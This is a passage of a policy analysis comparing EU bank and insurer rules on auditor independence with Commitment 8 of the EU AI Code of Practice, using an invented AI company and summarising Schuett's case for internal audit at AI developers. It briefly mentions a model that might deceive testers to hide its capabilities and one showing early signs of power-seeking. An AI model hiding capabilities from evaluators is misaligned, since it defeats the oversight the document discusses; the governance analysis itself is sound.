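| Removal of a head | Prior approval of the supervisory directors | Same approval; supervisors of significant banks learn the reasons | Keeps both and cites the directive's wider ban |
| Pay of a head | Supervisory directors or their remuneration committee oversee it directly | No link to the activities under control | Adds direct oversight by the supervisory directors |
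| Shared roles | Possible for risk management and compliance at smaller banks; never for audit | Risk management and compliance may be combined; audit should stay separate | The bank documents why a shared role is justified and deals with conflicts |

Most of these changes repeat the directive, but the draft also covers executives who head a control function. At some banks, the CRO sits on the executive board, which gives the CRO more influence over decisions. It is hard to see how the CRO can also be independent of that board, as the directive requires. The EBA's draft would allow this if the bank had safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as suitable performance targets, objective appraisal and pay, and an "independent mindset". An outsider could check the targets and pay, but not whether the CRO had an independent mindset.

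The draft also gives detailed instructions for a new duty under Article 88(3) of the directive. A bank must write an individual statement of the roles and duties of each executive, senior manager and key function holder, and draw up a map of duties with reporting lines and lines of responsibility. Supervisors can ask for both. They could use the map to check quickly whether the CRO works under the head of lending.

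### The banking associations' objections

Banks objected to these instructions more than to the independence rules. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments EBA Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) welcomed the revision in general but called the requirements on mapping and statements excessive. The committee represents the associations of Germany's private, public, cooperative, savings and mortgage bond banks. It argued that banks already describe everyone's duties in organisation charts, job descriptions and internal rules, and that the draft would make them compile almost all of this again in new formats. Small banks would have to do this work too, although CRD VI requires the EBA to spare them unnecessary effort.

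The committee listed many details that it thought went beyond the directive, including signatures on the individual statements, estimates of how much time senior managers need for their roles, and a duty on directors to prove on request that they have done their jobs. It thought that a signature could amount to a change in an employment contract, and that personal accountability could deter local business people from joining a bank's supervisory board. It also wanted the EBA to drop an optional template for the statements, because supervisors might come to treat it as compulsory.

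The German Banking Industry Committee's other main objection was about company law. It argued that in Germany's two-board system, a supervisory board has no authority to allocate duties below the executive level, so requiring it to approve the map would be unlawful. The European Banking Federation's *EBF comments on the EBA Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) asked the EBA to keep the references to national law and warned against using soft law, meaning guidelines, to shape how banks govern themselves. The *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* also asked for less overlap with a guide on governance and risk culture from the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks.

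On the individual statements, the German committee is right that Article 88(3) does not mention supervisory directors. Its claim that the map must also leave them out is weaker, because the directive requires the map to cover "the persons who are part of the governance arrangements", which could easily include the people who oversee the executives. The company-law argument is also limited, because Article 76(6) already requires supervisory directors to approve the removal of an audit head, a decision below the executive level. But the committee's concern about having them approve the whole distribution of work at a bank is reasonable, because that is much more intrusive than approving one dismissal.

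The complaint about paperwork is most convincing where the draft asks for information that a bank already keeps in another form, and least convincing for the reporting lines of the CRO and the audit head. A supervisor cannot judge whether these two are independent without knowing whom they answer to. A bank could probably satisfy both sides with an existing organisation chart if it showed their direct line to the supervisory directors.

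The German Banking Industry Committee called the independence of control functions "a fundamental principle of governance" and criticised the EBA for deleting the word "independent" from two passages of the draft. It wanted the guidelines to state at the start that the principle applies even where the text does not repeat it. After years of following such rules, the industry apparently finds the principle easier to accept than having to document compliance with it.

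The EBA usually answers consultation comments in detail when it publishes final guidelines, so a full reply would come then. The draft already partly answers the comments on company law, since it favours no particular board structure and claims not to interfere with how national law distributes powers. According to the committee, the EBA also emphasised at a public hearing on September 5, 2025 that it meant to guide banks rather than bind them. Two months later, the committee still wrote that the draft would in effect create "a binding and complex regulatory regime".

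## Independence rules for key functions in EU insurers

Solvency II, which has applied since 2016, sets capital and governance rules for EU insurers. Like the banking directive, it legally requires auditors to be independent. But it leaves more of the structure to each company and allows some auditors to hold a second role, which EU law forbids at even the smallest bank.

The principles are in Directive 2009/138/EC, which member states write into national law. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35 adds detail and binds insurers directly. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the insurance counterpart of the EBA, issues guidelines on both.

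### Four functions and one general rule

Insurers have four key functions under Solvency II: risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial. The first three have counterparts at banks. The actuarial function exists because an insurer collects premiums now and may pay claims decades later, so the insurer's financial health depends on an estimate of what those claims will cost.

| Key function | Main work | Independence rule |
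|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Monitors the insurer's overall risks and advises the board on them | General rule in Article 268 |
| Compliance | Advises the board on the law and assesses the risk of breaking it | General rule in Article 268 |
| Actuarial | Coordinates the estimate of future claims; gives opinions on underwriting and reinsurance | General rule in Article 268 |
| Internal audit | Evaluates the control system and the rest of the company's governance | General rule, plus Article 47 of the directive and a ban on other roles in Article 271 |

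The list is a minimum. The guidelines on the website of Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, allow an insurer to identify further key functions and its supervisor to challenge the choice. A stakeholder group argued that the directive recognised only four key functions, but EIOPA rejected this in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015).

Article 268 of the delegated regulation applies to all four functions. An insurer must arrange them and their reporting lines so that no influence compromises their ability to work objectively, fairly and independently. Their staff must have enough authority, resources and expertise, and unrestricted access to the information they need. They may approach any colleague on their own initiative and must promptly report any major problem in their area to the board. If a risk manager at a motor insurer suspects that premiums no longer cover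 the cost of repairs, she can question the pricing team and tell the board without asking the chief executive first.

However, "the board" may mean the executive board rather than the supervisory directors. Solvency II refers to the "administrative, management or supervisory body". In countries with two boards, national law decides which one this is, and if it does not specify, the delegated regulation defaults to the executive board. An auditor in such a country could therefore meet her EU reporting duty by reporting to the executives whose work she audits. The AI Code is stricter because, under it, assurance goes to the supervisory function or another suitable independent body.

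Articles 47, 268 and 271 also do not specify who may dismiss the head of a key function. A bank needs prior approval from its supervisory directors, but an insurer's chief executive could in principle dismiss its head of internal audit without it, unless national law or the company's own rules prevent this. The dismissed auditor could argue that Article 268 prohibits this kind of influence, but she would already have lost her job. The safeguard on pay is clearer, because Article 275 of the delegated regulation says bonuses for key function staff must not depend on the performance of the units they control.

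Insurers must tell supervisors who is responsible for each key function and ensure that these people are "fit and proper", meaning competent and honest. EIOPA took the view in 2015 that nominees do not need supervisors' approval before they start, although member states may require notification in advance. Supervisors can intervene later if someone proves to lack the necessary qualifications. As at banks, these checks concern competence and character more than willingness to disagree with a chief executive.

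### Risk management without a required CRO

Article 44 of Solvency II requires insurers to have a risk management function. The directive defines a function as a capacity to carry out practical tasks, and it can be a department or, at a small company, one person. Somebody must be responsible for the function, but that person does not need the title of chief risk officer (CRO). The EU insurance rules also do not require an independent senior manager with no other duties, as the banking directive generally does.

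The function monitors the risk management system and the insurer's overall risk profile, and identifies emerging risks. It also advises the board on strategic matters such as mergers and large investments, but none of these tasks gives it a veto.

The risk management function's position is most awkward at insurers that, with the supervisor's approval, calculate their required capital with their own model. Article 44 makes the function responsible for designing, testing and validating this model. Article 241 of the delegated regulation addresses the conflict by requiring that the people who validate the model be free from the influence of those who develop and run it. The two groups can still be teams in the same department, under one head. An AI company whose safety team both designs and judges the tests of a dangerous capability has much the same problem, and Commitment 8 of the Code contains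 no similar rule.

### What the auditor does

Article 47 of the directive, which EIOPA reproduces on the rulebook page *Internal audit*, requires an internal audit function that is "objective and independent from the operational functions". The function evaluates whether the control system and other elements of governance are adequate and effective. It reports its findings and recommendations to the board, which must decide what action to take on each one and ensure that it is carried out.

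Article 271 of the delegated regulation sets out the work in more detail. According to another rulebook page, EIOPA's *Internal audit function*, last updated in April 2024, the function must:

- keep an audit plan for the coming years that takes account of all activities and the complete system of governance;
- set its priorities according to risk;
- report the plan to the board;
- make recommendations and send the board a written report on them and on its findings at least once a year;
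- verify that the company complies with the board's decisions on those recommendations.

It may also carry out audits outside the plan where necessary.

Suppose an auditor finds that claims staff at the motor insurer close difficult cases early to meet a monthly target, and she recommends abolishing the target. The board must decide on her recommendation, not just note her report. If it abolishes the target, she later checks that managers have stopped using it.

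But the board can also decide to keep the target. The auditor must verify compliance with the board's decision, so if the board rejects her recommendation, she may have nothing to verify. She can raise the matter again in her next annual report. She has also gained an explicit decision by identifiable people, and a supervisor could ask them to explain it if customers later turn out to have lost money.

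### When an auditor may hold a second job

Article 271 begins with a flat prohibition: the people who carry out internal audit may not take responsibility for any other function. The next paragraph then allows them to carry out other key functions, such as compliance, if the insurer meets all three of these conditions:

1. The combination is appropriate to the nature, scale and complexity of the risks in the business.
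2. No conflict of interest arises for the people carrying out the audit.
3. Keeping separate auditors would impose costs that are disproportionate to the insurer's total administrative expenses.

The cost condition means that a large insurer could hardly ever use the exception, even if its business were simple. Whether a small insurer meets the condition is a matter of judgment. If it spends €3 million a year on administration and a separate auditor would cost €120,000, that cost equals 4% of its administrative spending. The article does not specify whether that is disproportionate. In 2015, EIOPA declined to describe which simplified arrangements would count as proportionate under its guidelines, because no list of the necessary conditions could be complete.

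The condition on conflicts is harder to meet. An audit plan has to take account of the complete system of governance, which includes the other key functions. An auditor who also runs compliance would eventually have to assess her own compliance work, which is a conflict of interest. The insurer could perhaps avoid this by hiring an outsider to audit compliance, but that costs money, and the insurer combined the jobs to save money. On a strict reading, few insurers should qualify.

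The exception is also hard to reconcile with a recital to the directive, which allows one person to carry out several functions in smaller and less complex insurers, "save as regards the internal audit function". A recital cannot override an operative rule, but it gives a supervisor a good reason to read the exception narrowly. Even read broadly, the exception covers only other key functions, so an auditor may not also sell policies or settle claims.

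### What guidelines and professional practice add

EIOPA's 2015 governance guidelines are more specific about the pressures on an auditor. Auditors should perform no operational functions, and no other function, including the other key functions, should have undue influence over them. The board should not influence an audit or the reporting of its results in a way that impairs the auditors' independence and impartiality. Auditors who transfer from elsewhere in the company should not audit activities they carried out during the period under review.

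The last rule is narrower than its counterpart in the IIA's Standards. Under the guideline, a claims manager who joins internal audit in July could not audit work the claims department did from January to June, but she could audit its work from July onwards almost at once. The IIA would presume that her objectivity was impaired for 12 months.

As with the EBA's guidelines, national supervisors must comply with EIOPA's guidelines or explain why they do not. EIOPA considers that a supervisor that declares compliance must make sure that insurers comply too. During the consultation, some respondents objected that local law obliged certain member states to implement the guidelines. This would make the guidelines legally binding there and could hold some insurers to stricter rules than others.

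Professional guidance covers much of what the law leaves open. The European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing (ECIIA), whose insurance committee included auditors from Allianz, AXA and Zurich, published *Internal Audit in the insurance industry Guidance* (2019). Under this guidance, the head of audit should report to a senior non-executive director, such as the chair of the audit committee. That committee appoints and removes the head of audit and approves the budget, subject to ratification by the supervisory body. The head of audit may present findings to it without interference from the chief executive.

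The ECIIA recommends that a company tell its supervisor when it proposes to replace its head of audit, and give the reasons. A member of the audit committee should also hold a documented exit interview with the outgoing head, separately from the chief executive's. This would give a head of audit whom the chief executive has pushed out at least one chance to tell a director why. The committee's chair should consider each year whether the head of audit has been in the job too long, since long tenure can impair objectivity.

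This is only good practice, though, so an insurer that ignores it does not break Solvency II. The ECIIA also says the exception in Article 271 allows auditors to perform operational functions in some circumstances, which is looser than the article's wording.

### Explaining independence to the public

Insurers must publish a yearly solvency and financial condition report. Article 294 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), as originally adopted, requires the report to describe how the internal audit function "maintains its independence and objectivity from the activities it reviews". The report must also describe the main roles of the key functions and assess whether the insurer's system of governance suits its risks.

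A customer, journalist or rival can therefore find out whether an insurer's auditor also runs compliance, if the description is specific enough. The article requires only a description, so an insurer might satisfy it with a paragraph on reporting lines copied from year to year. Still, a false description could later embarrass the insurer. The Code does not require AI companies to explain publicly how their assurance staff stay independent.

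### What changes on January 30, 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 revises Solvency II with rules that apply from January 30, 2027. It creates a category of "small and non-complex" insurers, with limits that include €1 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for claims) for life business and €100 million in annual premiums for other business. According to the European Commission's *Regolamento delegato (UE) 2026/269 della Commissione* (2026), which adapts the detailed rules, these insurers automatically get lighter requirements in areas including governance, disclosure and the review of written policies.

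The most important change for independence allows small and non-complex insurers to combine roles. The person responsible for risk management, compliance or the actuarial function may also run another of these functions, do other work in the company, or sit on the board. The insurer must manage potential conflicts of interest properly, and the combination must not compromise the person's ability to do the job. One executive could therefore be head of risk, head of compliance and a board member at the same time.

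Small insurers could already combine functions, but they had to justify this under the general principle of proportionality. The new category gives them a firmer right to combine functions. It also relaxes the standard, because the new rule requires insurers to manage conflicts of interest, whereas Article 271 requires that auditors have none.

This relief does not extend to internal audit. The new category lets a small insurer's head of risk join the board that the risk function advises, but an insurer that wants its head of risk to run internal audit as well would need a separate exception, such as the one in Article 271.

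Public reporting is also changing. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) describes the amendments as streamlining elements of narrative reporting, which includes descriptions like the one on audit independence. EIOPA has also revised its guidelines on reporting and disclosure, and its *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) states that the 2015 versions apply until the same date in January.

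### The plan to shorten the guidelines

On April 15, 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including those on governance, to reduce administrative burdens. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, reports that EIOPA wanted to delete around 83 of the 294 individual guidelines in these sets, or 28%. He confirms that some of these were in the governance set but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they included the guidelines on audit independence.

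Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the cuts were not meant to lower supervisors' expectations. EIOPA said the text it cut was redundant or already followed by companies and supervisors as a matter of course. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) objected to the second reason. It suggested that practices may be well established because the guidelines exist, and that they could erode as staff leave and their successors have no text to consult. This is a good argument, but the association did not apply it to the governance guidelines, where its only written comment concerned an outdated passage on how far back to look for criminal offences.

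Insurers also had reservations about shortening the guidelines. In *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), Insurance Europe pointed out that deleting a guideline saves a company little if the duty behind it remains in the directive or the delegated regulation. The federation also warned that deletions would make it harder for small companies and newcomers to work out what the law requires. On governance, it asked only for updates to some outdated explanatory notes.

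The consultation closed on July 8, 2026, and the shortened guidelines are due to apply from January 30, 2027. By late September, EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and cut them by about a third, according to Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*. The article does not name the sets, so it is unclear whether they include a final governance text. The EBA has already issued the final version of its guidelines for banks, with less prescriptive rules on mapping duties than in the draft, as A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) reported in November.

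If EIOPA deleted every guideline on audit independence, Articles 47 and 271 would still require independent auditors and restrict their other roles. The deletion would remove details that those articles omit, such as the rule that stops a former claims manager from auditing her own decisions. An insurer could still derive that rule from the word "objective" in Article 47, but its supervisor might not agree.

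## One AI company tested against all three sets of rules

The table compares the rules for the person who gives the board assurance. At a bank or insurer, this is the head of internal audit. "Required" means EU law imposes the rule or Signatories have committed to it. "Expected" means the rule comes from supervisors' guidelines, which a company may depart from with good reason. "Example only" refers to the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture. The Code column covers only Commitment 8.

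| | The Code | Bank rules | Insurer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Required that assurance reach the supervisory directors or another independent body; silent on whom the person works for | Required, direct to the supervisory directors | Required, to the board, which may mean the executive board |
| Separation from risk-taking | Example only, and perhaps not for assurance staff | Required | Required |
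| Appointment and dismissal | Silent | Required for dismissal; Article 76 is silent on appointment | Silent in Articles 47, 268 and 271 |
| Pay | Example only | Required | Required |
| Combination of roles | Silent | Required to hold no other role | Required to hold no other role, with a narrow exception |
| Access and resources | Required, as appropriate for the risks | Required | Required |
| Follow-up of findings | Example only | Expected | Required |
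| Outside approval of the person | Silent | Required at large banks | Silent on approval; required to notify the supervisor |

The Code's entry for follow-up is generous, because the provision behind it fits staff complaints better than audit findings. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, one indicator of a healthy culture is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports "appropriately".

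Where the Code is "silent" on an arrangement, the AI Office could still call it inappropriate, even though no specific rule forbids it. But the AI Office would have to argue the point, whereas a bank supervisor could usually cite an article.

### An invented assurance lead

The invented company in this example builds some of the most capable AI models and is too large for the Code's lighter rules. Its assurance lead takes daily instructions from the head of safety and reports once a quarter to a committee of supervisory directors. She receives 70% of her pay in company shares, and the chief executive can dismiss her without anyone else's approval. Last year, before she took the job, she helped design the evaluations the company uses to measure how dangerous its models are. She now has to tell the committee whether those evaluations are adequate.

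Financial law does not apply to this company, so the test is whether a large EU bank or insurer could give its head of internal audit a job on the same terms.

**Reporting line.** Her quarterly reports to the committee clearly satisfy the Code's requirement that assurance reach the supervisory directors. Commitment 8 has no rule on whether she may work for the head of safety the rest of the time, so that point is arguable. The company's position would be weak if he could edit her reports before the committee saw them.

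Bank rules would clearly not allow this arrangement. If the head of safety helps build the models, the internal auditor works under someone who manages the activity she reviews, which the EBA's guidelines rule out. If the head of safety only monitors risk, as a chief risk officer does, the company has placed internal audit inside another control function, and the directive forbids combining the two.

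The company might reply that she is an ordinary member of the safety team, not the head of anything. CRD VI (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/1619*, 2024) defines the head of a control function as the person "at the highest hierarchical level" who runs it day to day, and it protects only heads from dismissal. But a bank that made this argument would be admitting that it had no head of internal audit, which is also a breach. The Code leaves more room for the argument because it lets a Signatory assign assurance to any "relevant party", although the individuals it names as examples are senior.

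For an insurer, the arrangement clearly conflicts with Article 47 if the head of safety runs operations. If he runs risk management, a supervisor would have to judge whether his influence compromises her objectivity. It probably does, because his own work is part of what she has to assess. However, she reports quarterly, which is more often than the yearly minimum for insurers.

**Pay.** Suppose she earns €500,000 a year, including €350,000 in shares, and still holds €2 million in shares from earlier years. If one of her findings delays a launch and the share price falls by 10%, she loses €235,000, nearly half a year's pay.

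A bank may not tie her pay to the performance of the areas she reviews, but EU law allows some link to the results of the whole bank. If a bank has dozens of businesses, its share price depends little on any one of them. At an AI company, a few models may account for most of the value, so the share price depends largely on the activity she reviews. Tying her pay to it would therefore probably breach the bank rule, though this is arguable.

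The insurer's answer is arguable for a similar reason. An auditor's bonus may not depend on the performance of the units they audit, and an insurer's audit plan has to take account of all its activities. Read literally, the rule would prohibit basing an auditor's bonus on company results, but a supervisor might not go that far.

The case against the shares is weakest under the Code, which mentions incentives only as an example of healthy culture. EU law recognises the underlying problem, but it is strictest with outsiders. The European Parliament and Council required member states to ban bank supervisors' staff from trading shares in the banks they supervise, with limited exceptions for funds and the sale of existing holdings.

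**Dismissal.** A bank with this arrangement would clearly break the law, even if its chief executive consulted the directors first. Whether an insurer would break the law is arguable, because it depends on the general ban on influence that compromises an auditor's objectivity. An auditor who knows that a bad report could get her dismissed is under that kind of influence, even if the chief executive never mentions it.

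The word "appropriate" in the Code leads to much the same argument. On this point, an AI company and an insurer have more in common with each other than with a bank.

**Reviewing her own work.** If she gives the committee assurance on last year's evaluations, she clearly departs from EIOPA's guideline, which bars auditors from reviewing activities they carried out in the period under review. This year's evaluations are a harder case because someone else may have run them, but if they reuse her design, she would still be judging her own choices. The guideline does not clearly cover this, so a supervisor would have to rely on the word "objective" in Article 47.

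Her review of her own tests probably breaches the bank rules, though this is arguable. The EBA's guidelines bar auditors from operational tasks and from designing controls, but she did this work before she became an auditor. However, the directive requires internal audit to perform an "independent review", and hers is hard to call independent. If she had designed the tests while she was an auditor, she would clearly have breached both the bank and insurer rules.

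Commitment 8 has no rule against self-review, so the answer under the Code is arguable too. The Code does more to protect the evaluations themselves. Its glossary suggests peer review, or having independent third parties repeat the tests, as ways for a company to show that results are reproducible. Either check could expose a flaw in her design, but the committee would still rely on her to say whether the flaw mattered.

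The assurance lead's work on the evaluations would count in her favour if a supervisor assessed whether she was fit for the post, because it shows that she understands what she is reviewing. Even before CRD VI, significant banks had to send supervisors the results of their own checks on heads of control functions, according to Better Regulation's *Suitability assessment of key function holders by relevant institutions* (2021). Some national rules for insurers go beyond EU law. In Ireland, for example, the head of the actuarial function needs approval before starting, according to Mondaq's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026). The invented company could appoint its assurance lead without any outside check.

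### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | The Code | Bank rules | Insurer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board committee must approve her dismissal | Still arguable, but the company's case is stronger | Clear breach becomes probable compliance | Still arguable, but the company's case is stronger |
| Her pay no longer depends on the share price | The company can cite its incentives as a sign of healthy culture | Probable breach becomes compliance | Arguable becomes compliance |
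| A colleague reviews the evaluations | Still arguable, but the company's case is stronger | Probable breach becomes probable compliance | Clear departure from the guideline becomes compliance |

The first change has the greatest effect under bank rules, but it may not be enough. Article 76(6) requires approval from "the management body in its supervisory function", not from one of its committees. A bank could argue that the directors had delegated the decision, but having all of them approve it would be safer.

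The change to her pay would have to cover more than new share awards. A cash bonus that rose with sales of the company's latest model would create the same problem, whereas a bonus for finishing the audit plan would not. She would still own the €2 million in older shares. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her €200,000 instead of €235,000, so the company could comply with the rules on pay while barely changing her incentives. To fix that, it would have to ask her to sell the shares or keep her out of decisions likely to move their price.

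The third change depends on who the colleague is. The EBA's guidelines, and its answer to a question about them, bar "the staff of internal control functions" from operational tasks, so someone who still helps run the evaluations would not qualify. A junior member of her own team might formally qualify but would have to criticise their boss's design. An outside reviewer who reported directly to the committee would avoid both problems.

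Even with all three changes, the company would fail the bank test, because its assurance lead would still work for the head of safety. To pass, it would have to move her out of his department and give her the standing of a senior manager. The Code does not clearly require this, so a Signatory could protect its assurance lead's job, pay and objectivity and still have her report to the person whose work she reviews.

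### Limits of the comparison

The three sets of rules differ in legal force. Under Article 67 of the directive, as published by the Council of the European Union, a bank that breaks the governance rules can be fined up to 10% of its annual net turnover. For a bank with €10 billion in net turnover, that is €1 billion. Supervisors can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €1.4 million a day for this bank, for up to six months while a breach continues. They can temporarily ban the managers responsible from working in banks.

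An AI company with the same turnover would risk a fine of at most €300 million, and only if the AI Office could show a breach of the AI Act itself. The office could draw some support from the Code's glossary, which counts the governance arrangements in Commitment 8 as mitigations of systemic risk, because the Act requires such mitigations. The company could respond that a voluntary code cannot define the terms of a law.

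Banks also have supervisors who examine them continuously. A&O Shearman's *EBA final revised guidelines on SREP and supervisory stress testing* (2026) describes the main process, in which a supervisor combines the findings from all its work on a bank into one assessment. EU law requires supervisors to have enough expertise, resources and independence. The AI Office is much newer. When the Code was published in July 2025, the Code's chairs supported a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that, without changes to pay and recruitment, much of the best talent would go elsewhere.

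A weak arrangement is therefore more likely to be noticed at a bank, where the map of duties has to show reporting lines, than at an AI company, where the AI Office may have to ask about it. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires Signatories to keep track of key decisions in their management of systemic risk and to justify, on request, the practices they rely on. If the AI Office asked why the chief executive could dismiss the assurance lead without anyone else's approval, the absence of a rule against it would not be a sufficient justification.

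A bank's auditors cover the whole business, including its accounts, loans and computer systems, while the Code concerns only systemic risk. A Signatory could therefore comply even if its assurance lead never looked at sales or privacy. Such a specialist may know more about model evaluations than a general auditor, but a small specialist team has fewer people who can take over when one has a conflict of interest.

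The word "appropriate" also makes the Code's requirements depend on the company. The AI Office could reasonably expect more independence at a Signatory whose models could help someone build a biological weapon than at one whose models only just meet the definition of systemic risk. The bank rule on dismissal, by contrast, is the same for cautious and reckless lenders. The Code's flexibility could lead to stricter assurance at the most dangerous AI companies, but only if someone decides what "appropriate" requires there.

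The comparison may also become outdated quickly. The bank answers based on guidelines use the 2021 text, and the final revision applies from two months after its publication in all EU languages. A&O Shearman's list of changes does not include the independence of control functions, so these answers will probably hold. The Code's column could change more. The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. Guidance on who may dismiss an assurance lead would change one answer in that column from "silent" to "expected", even if the Code's text stayed the same.

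## The case for a bank-style internal audit function

The Code doesn't specify how independent an AI company's assurance has to be. Some researchers want AI companies to set up an independent internal audit function, as banks do. Schuett made the main argument for this, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could do it.

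### Why management should not be the board's only source

Schuett starts from the information gap between part-time directors and executives, and he thinks two features of AI development widen it.

First, the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities during training are often the people who develop it. They have strong incentives to finish and release it, so they may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not". Schuett acknowledges that a separate team may repeat the tests before release and that some companies also hire outside evaluators. These checks help with the final release decision, but a company also makes many decisions during training, when it may have only the developers' results.

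The second is that stopping is expensive. When Schuett wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed them to pausing if their safeguards were too weak for what a model could do. Because a pause would cost so much, the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate and may follow the framework only on paper. A company with no written commitment has much the same incentive, since any delay costs money.

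Schuett concludes from this that the board needs information from someone management does not control. An outside auditor could provide this as well as an employee could. But in his paper on the three lines model, Schuett argues that outsiders may lack context, that companies may not want to show them unfinished research, and that an outside audit usually covers only one point in time. He wants companies to have both internal and outside auditors.

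AI companies might object that some of their staff already do this work. Schuett found in 2022 that the biggest technology companies had internal audit functions, but these often neglected the harm AI could do to society. The smaller research labs usually had none. As far as he knew, employees who did similar work had other main duties and were not independent of management.

### What an auditor could do

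The benefit Schuett develops most is that auditors could find risk management that doesn't work. He describes four ways in which a company's tests can mislead it:

- The company may never test for a particular capability.
- A model may behave differently in the laboratory and in the hands of customers.
- The testers may read the results too generously.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could deceive its testers might hide what it is able to do.

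An auditor could ask how the company chose its tests and find out which ones other developers run. She could try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how far the tests generalise. She could also sit in on discussions of the results and challenge optimistic readings. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test models for deception themselves. That goes well beyond reviewing a process, and an auditor who ran such tests could not later give the board assurance on those tests.

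Schuett also expects internal audit to keep the board better informed, which matters more as directors take on more decisions about safety. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the board could overrule senior management on certain decisions, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its scaling policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models. A director with the power to block a release will struggle to use it well if all her information about the model comes from people who want to release it.

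The third benefit is that worried staff have someone to contact. In Schuett's example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditor, who does not work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditor is also an employee, the engineer would not have to disclose confidential and possibly dangerous details outside the company.

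Schuett accepts that taking complaints from engineers is not a typical job for internal audit. It could also create a conflict, since he wants the auditor to advise the engineer on what to do next, and the same auditor might later have to judge the complaint impartially. An engineer also has little reason to trust an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss immediately.

### Friction, capture and ability

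Schuett acknowledges that auditors take up the time of executives and senior researchers, who may see them as bureaucratic or fear that they will find mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that the board's response could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

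His reply is that such a delay can benefit the company as well as society. When Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet's market value fell by 9%, or $100 billion. This example supports his point only in part, because investors were punishing Google for an embarrassing public error, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A company might rationally accept more of that risk than society would, so the case for delay has to rest mainly on the public interest.

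Capture is a more serious problem. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every internal audit function. He recommends adding outside auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. His earlier paper also discusses research from other industries in which auditors colluded with managers instead of monitoring them. He thinks whether this happens depends on the people involved and on how a company sets up the function. If he is right, an AI company gains little from hiring a head of audit unless it also settles the details that bank rules cover, such as who can dismiss that person.

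The third limit is that an audit's quality depends on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and that AI tools could help both groups. When he wrote, there was also no established method for auditing the most capable models, and he expected any new method to go out of date quickly.

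Schuett does not think these limits outweigh the benefits. He also does not want to leave the decision to companies, which should not "grade their own homework", so he expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may include a duty to have internal audit. Writing before the Code was final, he thought it might contain rules on the subject, but the final text does not go as far as requiring internal audit.

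The evidence for Schuett's view is indirect. He could find no AI developer with an internal audit function that covered these risks, so nobody could study whether one worked. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors. Schuett also warns that a company may care more about being seen to have auditors than about what they find. He expects the first AI developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity.

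### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023.

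The statement on internal audit closely matched the bank model. It said that companies should have a team that assesses how well their risk management works, and that the team "must be organizationally independent from senior management" and report directly to the board. Of the 51 respondents, 51.0% strongly agreed, 35.3% somewhat agreed and 5.9% disagreed.

The 86.3% of respondents who agreed with internal audit was close to the average of 85.2% across all the practices, so it doesn't show unusually strong support. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), internal audit scored 1.29, which ranked it 36th out of 50. Outside audits of models scored 1.80, and 98% of respondents agreed with them.

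Staff at AI companies were less supportive of internal audit than other respondents, with a mean of 1.12 against 1.55, although they were more favourable than academics and civil society across the whole list. The difference on internal audit was not statistically significant, and with only 25 company respondents it could easily be chance.

The survey also cannot show why people answered as they did. Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording raised agreement, and they say their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew. A respondent who wanted an audit team that worked under a chief risk officer could not say so, because a single statement covered both whether the team should exist and whether it should be independent. The survey is best read as showing that experts did not object to the idea in 2023, before the Code existed and before anyone had proposed a detailed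 design.

### What the auditors would examine

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact in London, proposed a design for an internal audit function. They intended it to inform guidance on Commitment 8 of the Code. They divide the work into audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance.

| Level | What auditors check | What they would miss | How fast findings go out of date |
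|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous capabilities and safeguards block harmful answers | Theft of the model, against which such safeguards offer no protection | Quickly |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it | More slowly |
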